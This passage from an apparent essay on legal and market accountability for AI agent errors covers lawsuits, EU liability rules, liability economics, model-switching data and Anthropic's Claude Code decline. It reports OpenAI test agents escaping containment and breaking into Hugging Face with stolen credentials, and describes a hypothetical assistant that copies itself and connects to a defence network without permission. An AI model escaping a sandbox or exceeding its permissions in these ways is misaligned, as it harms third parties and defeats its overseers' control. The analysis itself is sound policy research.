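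On 12 July 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the main claims. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that a vendor can be liable under federal discrimination law as an employer's "agent", meaning a person or firm to whom the employer has delegated a task. In this case the task was rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The court declined to distinguish between decisions by software and decisions by people, because employers could otherwise escape the law by having software make their decisions.

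The court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Courts assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court decided only that Mobley could win his remaining claims if he proved those allegations.

In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join the age claim against Workday, applying a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as a low bar. On 22 June 2026 it also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law Workday would be liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not the employers were liable.

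Workday denies the allegations, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and the judge will hear the request on 9 March 2027. Workday argues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that its customers decide whom to reject and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the group. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

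That comparison would be more persuasive if it used rejection rates. Most job applications fail anyway, so a biased tool could reject older applicants more often without producing any new kind of outcome. The case against Workday began in 2023, but the court has not found that the company's tools discriminate.

If the agency theory survives, it will matter most for vendors whose software makes decisions about people on behalf of many customers, because only the vendor or a large group of plaintiffs can see a pattern across hundreds of employers. Each employer sees only its own applicants. But the theory rests on the wording and purpose of employment discrimination laws. A shopper who did not get a refund could not simply rely on it, and it does not obviously extend from Workday to the provider of an underlying model.

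### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further by treating software as a product. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a cut-off that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved by a day. The explanatory recitals in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirm that the law covers software supplied over the internet and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

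Several of its rules address the problems that customers face under vendors' contracts:

- A contract cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a liability cap has no effect on these claims.
- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model provider could therefore owe compensation for a flaw in a model that an application vendor has built into its agent.
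- A manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale, including those that an update introduces.
- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vendors of language models will probably use this defence often, since nobody fully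 understands why the models make particular errors.

These rules cover a narrow range of losses. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a company can claim only by taking over an injured person's rights, as an insurer may do after paying out. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim.

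| What the AI does | Is there a claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos from a home computer | Yes, if a defect caused it and recovering the photos costs money |
| Deletes photos that a freelance photographer also uses for work | No, because the photographer uses the data partly for work |
| Deletes a company's production database | No, because the claimant is a company and uses the data for work |
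| Wrongly refuses a $60 refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Screens out older job applicants | No, because discrimination alone does not qualify |

A European company in PocketOS's position would therefore have no claim under the directive. Moffatt's loss would not qualify either, because it was purely financial. The company could still sue under its contract or national negligence law, where those allow it.

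A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission put forward in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault, might have filled some of these gaps. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. A retailer suing over a deleted database would still have had to prove fault, but might have found it easier to connect the fault to the damage.

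The Commission announced plans in February 2025 to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Claims that fall outside the product rules are therefore still governed by the separate laws of 27 countries.

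### American lawsuits against model providers

In the United States, the most prominent cases against a model provider in 2026 come from state governments. Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing the company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

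California's suit of 16 November 2026 is more closely related to agent errors. Some of the facts are undisputed. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

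California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

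California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack were one violation, the two entities would together owe $3.5 million. If the court instead counted each user whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the entities would owe $5 billion.

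A state can sue an AI vendor without being its customer, so the liability caps and arbitration clauses in customer contracts don't block the suit. It can also sue when no single victim's loss would justify the legal fees. But attorneys general choose cases with serious or widespread harm, and are unlikely to sue over an agent that gets 2 refunds in 100 wrong.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would now defeat Air Canada's argument in California. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

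### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay

Economists' standard test for such laws is whether they put liability on the right party, which Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) is generally whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Steven Shavell worked out how different liability rules affect people's precautions in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). A party that has to pay for the whole harm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

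Who can prevent a refund agent's error most cheaply depends on the error. A retailer can block refunds above $200 by changing one setting. But if the underlying model misreads dates, 1,000 retailers might each spend $2,000 a year checking receipts, or $2 million in total, while the model provider might fix the problem for $500,000. In that case, the provider should be liable for the error. If the provider had to pay for every error, however, retailers would have less reason to set limits. The EU directive allows for this by letting courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

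In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell added that liability deters too little if the party at fault cannot pay. Such a party chooses its spending on precautions, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *A*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *L* is the harm and *A* is the most that the party can pay. Any harm beyond *A* has no effect on its choice.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm to outsiders, and a $200,000 yearly testing programme would halve that chance. The programme prevents $250,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth buying. Whether anyone buys it depends on who is liable:

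| Who is liable | Most it can pay | What it saves each year by testing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| A start-up application vendor | $3 million | $15,000 |
| A large model provider | More than $50 million | $250,000 |

Only the large provider has enough at stake to justify the testing. The start-up may be better placed to do it, since it knows what its product is for, but it would rather risk bankruptcy than spend $200,000 on testing that saves it $15,000. If the law makes both companies liable, the provider has a reason to insist on the testing before it lets the start-up use its model. Required insurance could have a similar effect if premiums reflected the risk.

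This example also shows a limit of Tsoy's result that moving liability from firms to the provider changes only the fees. That result applies to losses that the firms would have paid. The start-up would have paid at most $3 million, so making the provider liable for the other $47 million adds an incentive that neither company had before.

Clerks, like the start-up, often cannot pay for the harm their errors cause. Vicarious liability makes the employer pay instead, because the employer has the money and can supervise the clerk. *Moffatt* makes the deployer of an AI system liable in a similar way. This works well if the deployer can correct the system, but the retailer in the refund example cannot retrain the model.

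Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better when companies know more than the government about their own risks. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A start-up that could not pay for the $50 million of damage its agent might cause is therefore a good candidate for regulation. Everyday refund errors are hard to address either way, because victims rarely sue and a regulator would struggle to set and check an acceptable error rate for every use.

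### Making the agent itself answerable

So far, every party that could pay has been a company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will eventually also have to act on AI agents directly, because agents will make so many unsupervised decisions that their owners will often be unable to prevent harm, however much liability the owners face. If an agent pursues goals, a penalty that sets those goals back could deter it, whether or not it is conscious.

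A court would first have to identify which agent to penalise. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, and together they connect the home to a defence contractor's network without permission. Months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection.

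Arbel and colleagues distinguish the problem of "thin" identification, which means tracing each action to a responsible human, from that of "thick" identification. The latter means telling the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Any action on its behalf would need a digital certificate traceable to the owners, which would solve the thin problem. The thick problem is supposed to solve itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single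 agents with something to lose, and would take care to avoid paying damages.

This would give an AI agent something to lose, which the refund agent lacks. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the opposing view that the law does not treat AI systems as responsible, and so only needs to divide rights and duties among humans. They reply that human liability is not enough when humans cannot control what their agents do. But a company that cannot control an agent can still decide whether to release it and how much access to give it, and liability affects those decisions.

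Another objection, suggested by Shavell's reasoning, is that an owner could give a risky A-corp just enough money to run. A $50 million claim would then bankrupt it, but the threat of that claim wouldn't deter it much more than the threat of a $1 million claim. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm. This helps, but it again relies on holding humans liable. The law could also require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money.

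The proposal also assumes that agents plan around their future resources, but the refund agent does not. In court cases so far, identifying the software has been easier than deciding which company should be held responsible for it. Tracing actions to humans is already useful where many agents work together, but penalising the agents themselves is meant for much more independent systems.

### How much a few rulings can show

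Court judgments are a poor sample of AI errors. Most people who suffer a small loss never sue, and most who do sue settle or give up. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the two sides tend to settle when the outcome is obvious. The cases that reach judgment are therefore unusually uncertain, and the share that victims win is little guide to how often vendors or deployers are at fault.

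*Moffatt* shows how little a company may pay even when it is liable. Suppose 1,000 travellers had each lost C$650.88 through the same wrong answer, and one in 100 had sued and won. The airline would have paid ten awards of C$812.02, or about C$8,100, for C$651,000 of harm. A C$20,000 precaution would have cost more than the awards it prevented, although publicity and legal fees might have changed the calculation. Shavell describes the same shortfall for a party that cannot pay, but here the company has the money and most victims don't claim it.

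Liability can also influence vendors without any court judgments. A vendor's lawyers may insist on more testing because they have read about *Mobley*, and no court record would show this. But they may instead advise the vendor to rewrite its contract or to describe its product as a tool that leaves every decision to the customer. Either change would reduce the vendor's legal risk without preventing errors.

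To find out which response is more common, researchers would need error rates from before and after a change in the law, preferably for both affected and unaffected products. The EU directive may allow such a comparison, because it covers the loss of private data but not of data used for work. If liability makes vendors more careful, agents for home computers should improve faster than similar agents for offices. Even then, the difference could be small, because a provider that makes its model less likely to delete files improves both kinds of agent.

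## Market data on whether customers leave

A customer that gets no compensation through its contract or the courts can still leave the vendor. The firing argument depends on customers leaving because of errors. Researchers now have fairly good data on which models people use and for how long, but much less on why people stop using them.

Most of the public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers more than 400 models through a single interface. A developer there can switch models by changing a name in the software, still pays OpenRouter, and can name a second model as a fallback. This makes the switching cost, meaning the money, time and retesting needed to change vendor, unusually low. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately app developers and start-ups, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that it handles only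 about 2% of the world's language model use. If customers stay with a vendor even on OpenRouter, most customers elsewhere probably stay too, but customers leaving there wouldn't show that a retailer with a refund agent would leave.

### Turnover among models and among vendors

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected usage figures from OpenRouter's website. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. None of the ten had been released as of February. The leading model provider also changed during the year. Anthropic's share reached 50% early in the year, Google's was just above 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after it released a cheap coding model in late August. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the finding that turnover is frequent in a 2026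 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

Customers in this market appear to leave all the time. Borri and colleagues studied the market with better data, using licensed, anonymous account records from January 2024 to April 2026 that include what each account paid. Their paper is mainly about share prices, but its appendix checks several of the earlier findings.

| | By tokens | By spending |
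|---|---|---|
| Top ten models still in the top ten 12 weeks later | 35% | 35% |
| Top ten model providers still in the top ten 12 weeks later | 85% | 80% |
| Change in concentration among providers, January 2024 to April 2026 | −26% | +72% |

Six or seven of the ten leading models drop out of the top ten within 12 weeks, but only one or two of the ten leading providers do. Most of the turnover is therefore among models rather than providers.

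The last row uses a standard index that adds up the squares of the providers' percentage shares. By tokens, the market went from the equivalent of between six and seven equal-sized providers to nine. By spending, it went from five to about three. The two measures diverge because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheap. In April 2026 they accounted for 48% of tokens but 15% of spending, so their tokens cost about a fifth as much on average as those from closed models. Customers can therefore move a lot of text to cheap models without reducing the expensive vendors' revenue much. Spending is the better guide to a vendor's incentive, which depends on the profit it could lose, although neither measure shows profit.

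The two papers partly describe different things, although Borri and colleagues present their findings as a correction. Demirer and colleagues tracked models and token shares over a single year and could not see what customers paid. The rise in concentration is measured from a week in January 2024 to April 2026. OpenRouter handled less than a thousandth as much text in that first week, so some of the rise may reflect its own growth.

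### Where a model's customers go

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found no obvious change in the use of rival models. Demirer and colleagues found that the old model lost almost exactly as much use as the new one gained, and that much the same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet followed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, quickly became popular without any visible fall in the use of other models, so it seems to have brought in new work.

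Customers who replace a model with the same vendor's newer one keep paying that vendor, so it loses no revenue over the old model's errors. The vendor still has a reason to make the newer model good, because those customers could have gone to a competitor.

These charts show totals, so they could conceal the exchange of unhappy customers that Hirschman described. It takes account-level records to detect that.

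Many customers also use several models at once, which makes leaving harder to define. Fradkin found that the users of two coding apps and two chat apps split their requests among different models. In the records that Borri and colleagues studied, the average account had used more than five models, and 70% of accounts had used at least two providers. Yet only 36% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, which may be because developers try several models and then build each application on one.

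Established companies seem to concentrate their use even more. In Demirer and colleagues' records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, just over half of firms used a single model in a typical month in mid-2025, down from more than 75% two years earlier. Most firms with several models still gave over 90% of their use to one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. But the Azure figures cover mostly OpenAI's models, so a firm that also bought Claude from Anthropic could appear to use only one model.

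A customer that already uses a second vendor can leave the first more easily, which makes its threat of leaving more believable. It can also shift work to the second vendor without cancelling anything. If a retailer moves 30% of its refund requests to another agent after a bad week, the first vendor sees a dip in usage that could equally come from a quiet month for refunds.

### How customers respond to prices

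Economists measure how readily customers move by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at −1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, which means that a host that raises its price by 10% loses about 10% of its usage. That response is mild, given that the hosts offer the same model through the same interface. Some of the drop may not come from customers' decisions, because OpenRouter's software factors in price when users let it choose the host.

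Borri and colleagues ran the same regression on their own records and got 0.28, which they could not distinguish from zero. With the usual margins of error, the first estimate ranges from about −1.5 to −0.7 and the second from −0.4 to 1.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Both papers used posted prices and the same controls, so the difference probably comes from the data. The public pages show usage only for the ten largest hosts of each model, and only since April 2025.

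Neither number measures how readily customers would switch model providers. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University student paper, comes closer by grouping each provider's models into flagship, balanced and value products. The estimated elasticity is −0.78, or −1.10 under a different assumption about market size. When one product's price changes, customers move about 15 times more readily to products of the same type, open or proprietary, than to the other type. A provider of proprietary models therefore competes mainly with a few similar companies.

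If customers respond this weakly to prices, they may respond even less to small differences in reliability. Prices are listed on a web page, but telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one takes thousands of checked decisions. Customers may also put up with high prices because they care more about quality, however. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude handled more tokens on OpenRouter. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have had strengths that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. Customers would be rewarding a vendor for making fewer errors only in the first case.

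### How long new accounts stay

Borri and colleagues also followed accounts for twelve weeks after they first used a provider's models. Across the five providers compared, between 41% and 58% of these accounts used the same provider again within that time. In the twelfth week, 12.8% of Anthropic's new accounts were still active, compared with 6.4% of Meta's. DeepSeek kept the most accounts for the first five weeks, and Anthropic did from the sixth week on.

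The 87% of Anthropic accounts that were inactive in the twelfth week should not all be counted as lost customers. The records don't include reasons for leaving, but many of these accounts were probably just trying a model out, and an account that skipped the twelfth week but returned in the thirteenth counts as inactive. Counting inactive accounts is closer to counting shoppers who visit a shop once than to counting employers who dismiss a clerk. The gap between Anthropic and Meta may reflect who their users are, since someone who writes software every day has more reason to return each week than someone who wanted one translation.

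*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracked users of individual models month by month. Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. These figures are higher partly because users are more likely to be active at some point in a month than in one particular week, and partly because the study singled out the groups that lasted longest. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had found the first model able to do a certain job and then built their systems around it. This is plausible, but the study had no information on what the users were building.

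They also found that some users of DeepSeek's models came back after a break, perhaps because they had tried the alternatives and liked them less. A vendor loses much less when customers return after two months than when they leave for good.

### Surveys of buyers and users

Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, asked 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies whether they had changed AI models or vendors over the past year. It found that 11% had switched vendors, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had not changed models. Menlo Ventures concluded that switching vendors was relatively easy but increasingly rare, and that companies changed models for performance rather than price.

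Menlo Ventures' survey ranked Anthropic first, with 32% of business use against OpenAI's 25%. Andreessen Horowitz ranked OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending, after surveying 100 executives at very large companies in January 2026 or shortly before (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The results could both be correct, because Menlo Ventures measured use and included start-ups, while Andreessen Horowitz measured spending and excluded them. Neither firm surveyed a random sample, and each had a reason to favour its result because it has invested in the company it ranked first.

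Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three families of models. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. They also report that switching costs are rising, though they give no figure. Both findings can be true if companies use different models for different jobs. A company might write software with Claude and answer customers with a GPT model, and still find it expensive to move either job to another model.

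A vendor can lose much of its market share while hardly any of its customers leave. Menlo Ventures reports that OpenAI's share of business use halved between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, but spending on access to models more than doubled in roughly the last six months of that period. For example, a vendor whose share fell from half of a $4 billion market to a quarter of a $10 billion market would still increase its sales from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Wang and colleagues found that spending on all three leading providers grew strongly even as their shares shifted. Losing share still hurts a vendor because it misses out on new business, but its managers may not feel this as a punishment.

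Among individual users, errors are the most common complaint. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of people who use AI chatbots, conducted mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 answers to a question about the most frustrating limitation, 38 (22.4%) named hallucination, meaning that the chatbot makes up facts or sources. Excessive refusals came second, with 15.3%. The survey did not ask people who had switched chatbots why they switched.

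Everyone who complained in this survey was still using at least one chatbot, and 82% of those who listed their chatbots used two or more. They also rated the leading products almost identically on a five-point scale, with Claude at 3.80 and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both at 3.78. Someone annoyed by made-up sources has little reason to leave if the alternatives seem no better. By contrast, 14 of the 69 people who paid for ChatGPT said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. The question was hypothetical, though, and people often do less than they say they will.

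### Why older versions stay in use

Some customers stay with both their vendor and the model version they already use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines requests for open-weight models made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that the researchers' company runs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models received the most requests, about 32% of the total for the models shown, even though newer DeepSeek models were available. An older model from Alibaba's Qwen family also remained in wide use. Wang and colleagues found that large companies, too, often kept OpenAI's older models because they "work well enough".

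Li and colleagues suggest that a company sticks with a version because it has already tuned its prompts to it, tested it and approved the results. Their data cover a single quarter, so they could not observe customers deciding whether to upgrade. But the explanation makes sense even if the new version is better on average.

Suppose the old version of the refund agent makes 20 errors in the retailer's 1,000 weekly requests and the new one makes 15. Ten of those 15 are in requests that the old version handled correctly. The retailer's staff know how the old version fails, and may have set up a check for gift receipts because it often misreads them. After the upgrade there are fewer errors, but most are in requests that nobody is checking. The retailer has to repeat its tests to find them, and in a bank or a hospital someone may have to approve the system again.

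Changing vendor costs more still. By the earlier formula for comparing vendors, the retailer would have to check about 2,300 decisions from each agent to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, checking 4,600 decisions costs $9,200. If connecting the new agent to the retailer's systems and rewriting its instructions costs another $15,000, the switch costs $24,200. Halving the error rate would prevent five wrongful payments of $60 a week, so the retailer would need about 81 weeks to recover its money. The old vendor may well have caught up by then. This calculation leaves out the five wrongful refusals that the switch would also prevent each week, because those savings go to the shoppers.

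Some customers switch models quickly. Menlo Ventures reports that the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16% within a month of Claude 4's release. Demirer and colleagues found that people adopted new models quickly for programming and more slowly for marketing. Programmers can often test a new model easily by running the software and seeing whether it works. The refund agent's work is harder to check, so its errors are also more likely to go unnoticed.

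A vendor can keep a customer who knows about its agent's errors, which weakens the firing argument. The customer may be right to stay, because an agent that fails in familiar ways can be safer to use than one that fails less often but unpredictably. Even loyal customers have to stop using an old model when the vendor withdraws it, so a fall in its use may mean only that it is no longer for sale.

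### Leaving because of an error

An employer might replace a clerk because a better or cheaper one applied for the job, or because the clerk kept making mistakes. People who say that the threat of firing keeps clerks careful mean only the second case. Customers also leave vendors for different reasons, and the usage data don't distinguish between them. A customer's departure is comparable to firing a clerk for mistakes only if the customer would have stayed had the error not happened.

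It is not always clear whether a customer left over errors or simply switched to a better product. A retailer that moves to a more accurate agent is in a sense leaving because of the old agent's errors, even if no single mistake prompted the decision. Such competition can make agents better, much as selection improves a workforce. But it reduces errors only if customers compare agents on errors as well as on speed, price and benchmark scores.

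The little evidence on why customers switch doesn't separate these reasons. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo Ventures survey that asked organisations why they moved to a new model. They could evidently choose more than one answer, and 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. "Performance" might mean that the old model made too many mistakes, or that the new one could do something the old one couldn't. The reputation condition depends on the share of customers who leave over errors, which nobody can yet estimate reliably.

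### A study that would isolate the effect of errors

A researcher could measure this share by looking at what customers do after a well-publicised failure at one vendor, and comparing them with the customers of vendors that had no such failure. The charts that Demirer and colleagues drew, which follow the use of several models for 20 days before and after a release, could serve as a template. The calculation is

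effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

where *A*₀ is the share of the affected vendor's customers who stay through the eight weeks before the failure, and *A*₁ is the share who stay through the eight weeks after it. *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the same shares for the unaffected vendors. Suppose the affected vendor's figure falls from 90% to 84%, while the others' falls from 90% to 88% because of a general slowdown. The effect is −6 − (−2), or −4 percentage points, so the failure drove away 4 customers in 100. Looking only at the affected vendor would have given 6.

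The comparison has to follow each vendor's existing customers, because total usage counts each switch twice. If two vendors have 10,000 customers each and 400 leave the first for the second, the first loses 4% and the second gains 4%, so the difference is 8 points, twice the true effect. Following existing customers gives the correct 4 points because it excludes the 400 newcomers. The researcher should also exclude customers who used both vendors before the failure, who could be a large share of customers on OpenRouter.

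Choosing which failure to study is harder than doing the arithmetic. The failure needs a clear date, no new model or price change in the same weeks, and one vendor that customers hold responsible. The loss of PocketOS's database is a poor choice because it involved three companies. The decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after which some users cancelled, is more promising. Because a vendor's usage can move by several points for no obvious reason, the researcher would need to repeat the calculation for several failures and for dates on which nothing happened. If those dates often produced an effect of 4 points, an effect of that size after a failure would be very weak evidence that the failure drove customers away.

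A failure can also make people trust all AI agents less. Some of the unaffected vendors' customers would then leave too, and the calculation would understate the failure's effect. But a loss shared across the industry would give the vendor at fault little reason to be more careful than its competitors.

This design would measure the response to famous failures, but most of the refund agent's errors will never be in the news. To study those errors, a researcher could compare a vendor's customers who received a faulty update with those who didn't, ideally where the recipients were chosen at random. If 6% of the customers who received it cancelled within three months and 5% of the others did, the fault caused 1 customer in 100 to cancel. With 10,000 customers in each group, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Vendors often release updates in stages and know who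 has cancelled, so they could make this comparison from their own records.

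## What vendors did after known failures

Records of individual failures cannot replace a study like that, but they show what vendors changed and who got them to change it. Five failures between April 2025 and October 2026 left enough public evidence to compare who noticed the failure, how long that took, who bore the loss, what the vendor changed and whether its customers stayed.

### The decline of Claude Code

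For much of March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the decline to three separate changes.

| In force | What Anthropic did | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium | Faster but less thorough work |
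| 26 March to 10 April | Tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and usage limits that ran out early |
| 16 to 20 April | Instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions, and usually no more than 100 at the end | Worse code |

The first change lowered the default setting from high to medium, deliberately trading some quality for speed. A model generally does better the longer it works on a problem, but at the high setting Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's own tests, the medium setting was much faster and only slightly worse. Users soon complained, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. After nearly five weeks, Anthropic restored the old default.

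The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software kept clearing it at every later step, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits early. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

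Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and saw no loss of quality. It ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A customer could hardly have measured a drop that small in the four days this version lasted. If a success rate falls from 80% to 77%, detecting the change takes about 2,900 tasks under each version, by the earlier formula for comparing vendors.

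At least one of the three changes was in effect on about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the normal variation in feedback. It credits the fixes to users who sent reports through the product or posted examples that engineers could reproduce, which is an example of what Hirschman called voice rather than exit.

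According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had gone from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. InfoQ thinks the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, though the postmortem does not confirm everything Laurenzo reported. Other outside figures are harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security firm's chief executive who measured a 47% drop in code quality. The article also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so Veracode's tests are little evidence of a decline in March.

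Anthropic's first response was less candid than its postmortem. Nolan reports that the company initially implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. It later explained some of the changes as improvements for users. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspects that Anthropic cleared old reasoning to save money and that speed was an excuse. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The dispute matters because Klein and Leffler's condition is about a firm that knowingly skimps, which would exclude a bug. Outsiders can't easily settle it, since less reasoning makes an answer both faster and cheaper to produce.

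On 23 April Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. This gave them back some use of the product but did not pay for any work they had lost. The company also promised several new controls:

- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- It will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions.
- It will release any change that might reduce quality gradually, after a longer trial period.

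These controls address the causes that Anthropic identified, but they are still promises. One Reddit user reported that the instruction to be brief was still in the software after Anthropic said it had removed it.

### What the decline cost Anthropic

Some users told reporters or wrote online that they had cancelled, but nobody has published a count. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion by late April, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. If revenue tripled evenly over four months, it grew by about 32% a month. A failure that drove away 5% of revenue in one month would have reduced that month's growth to about 25%, and outsiders would still have seen only fast growth. The $30 billion figure also dates from the week of the postmortem, too early to reflect any customers who left when their contracts ended.

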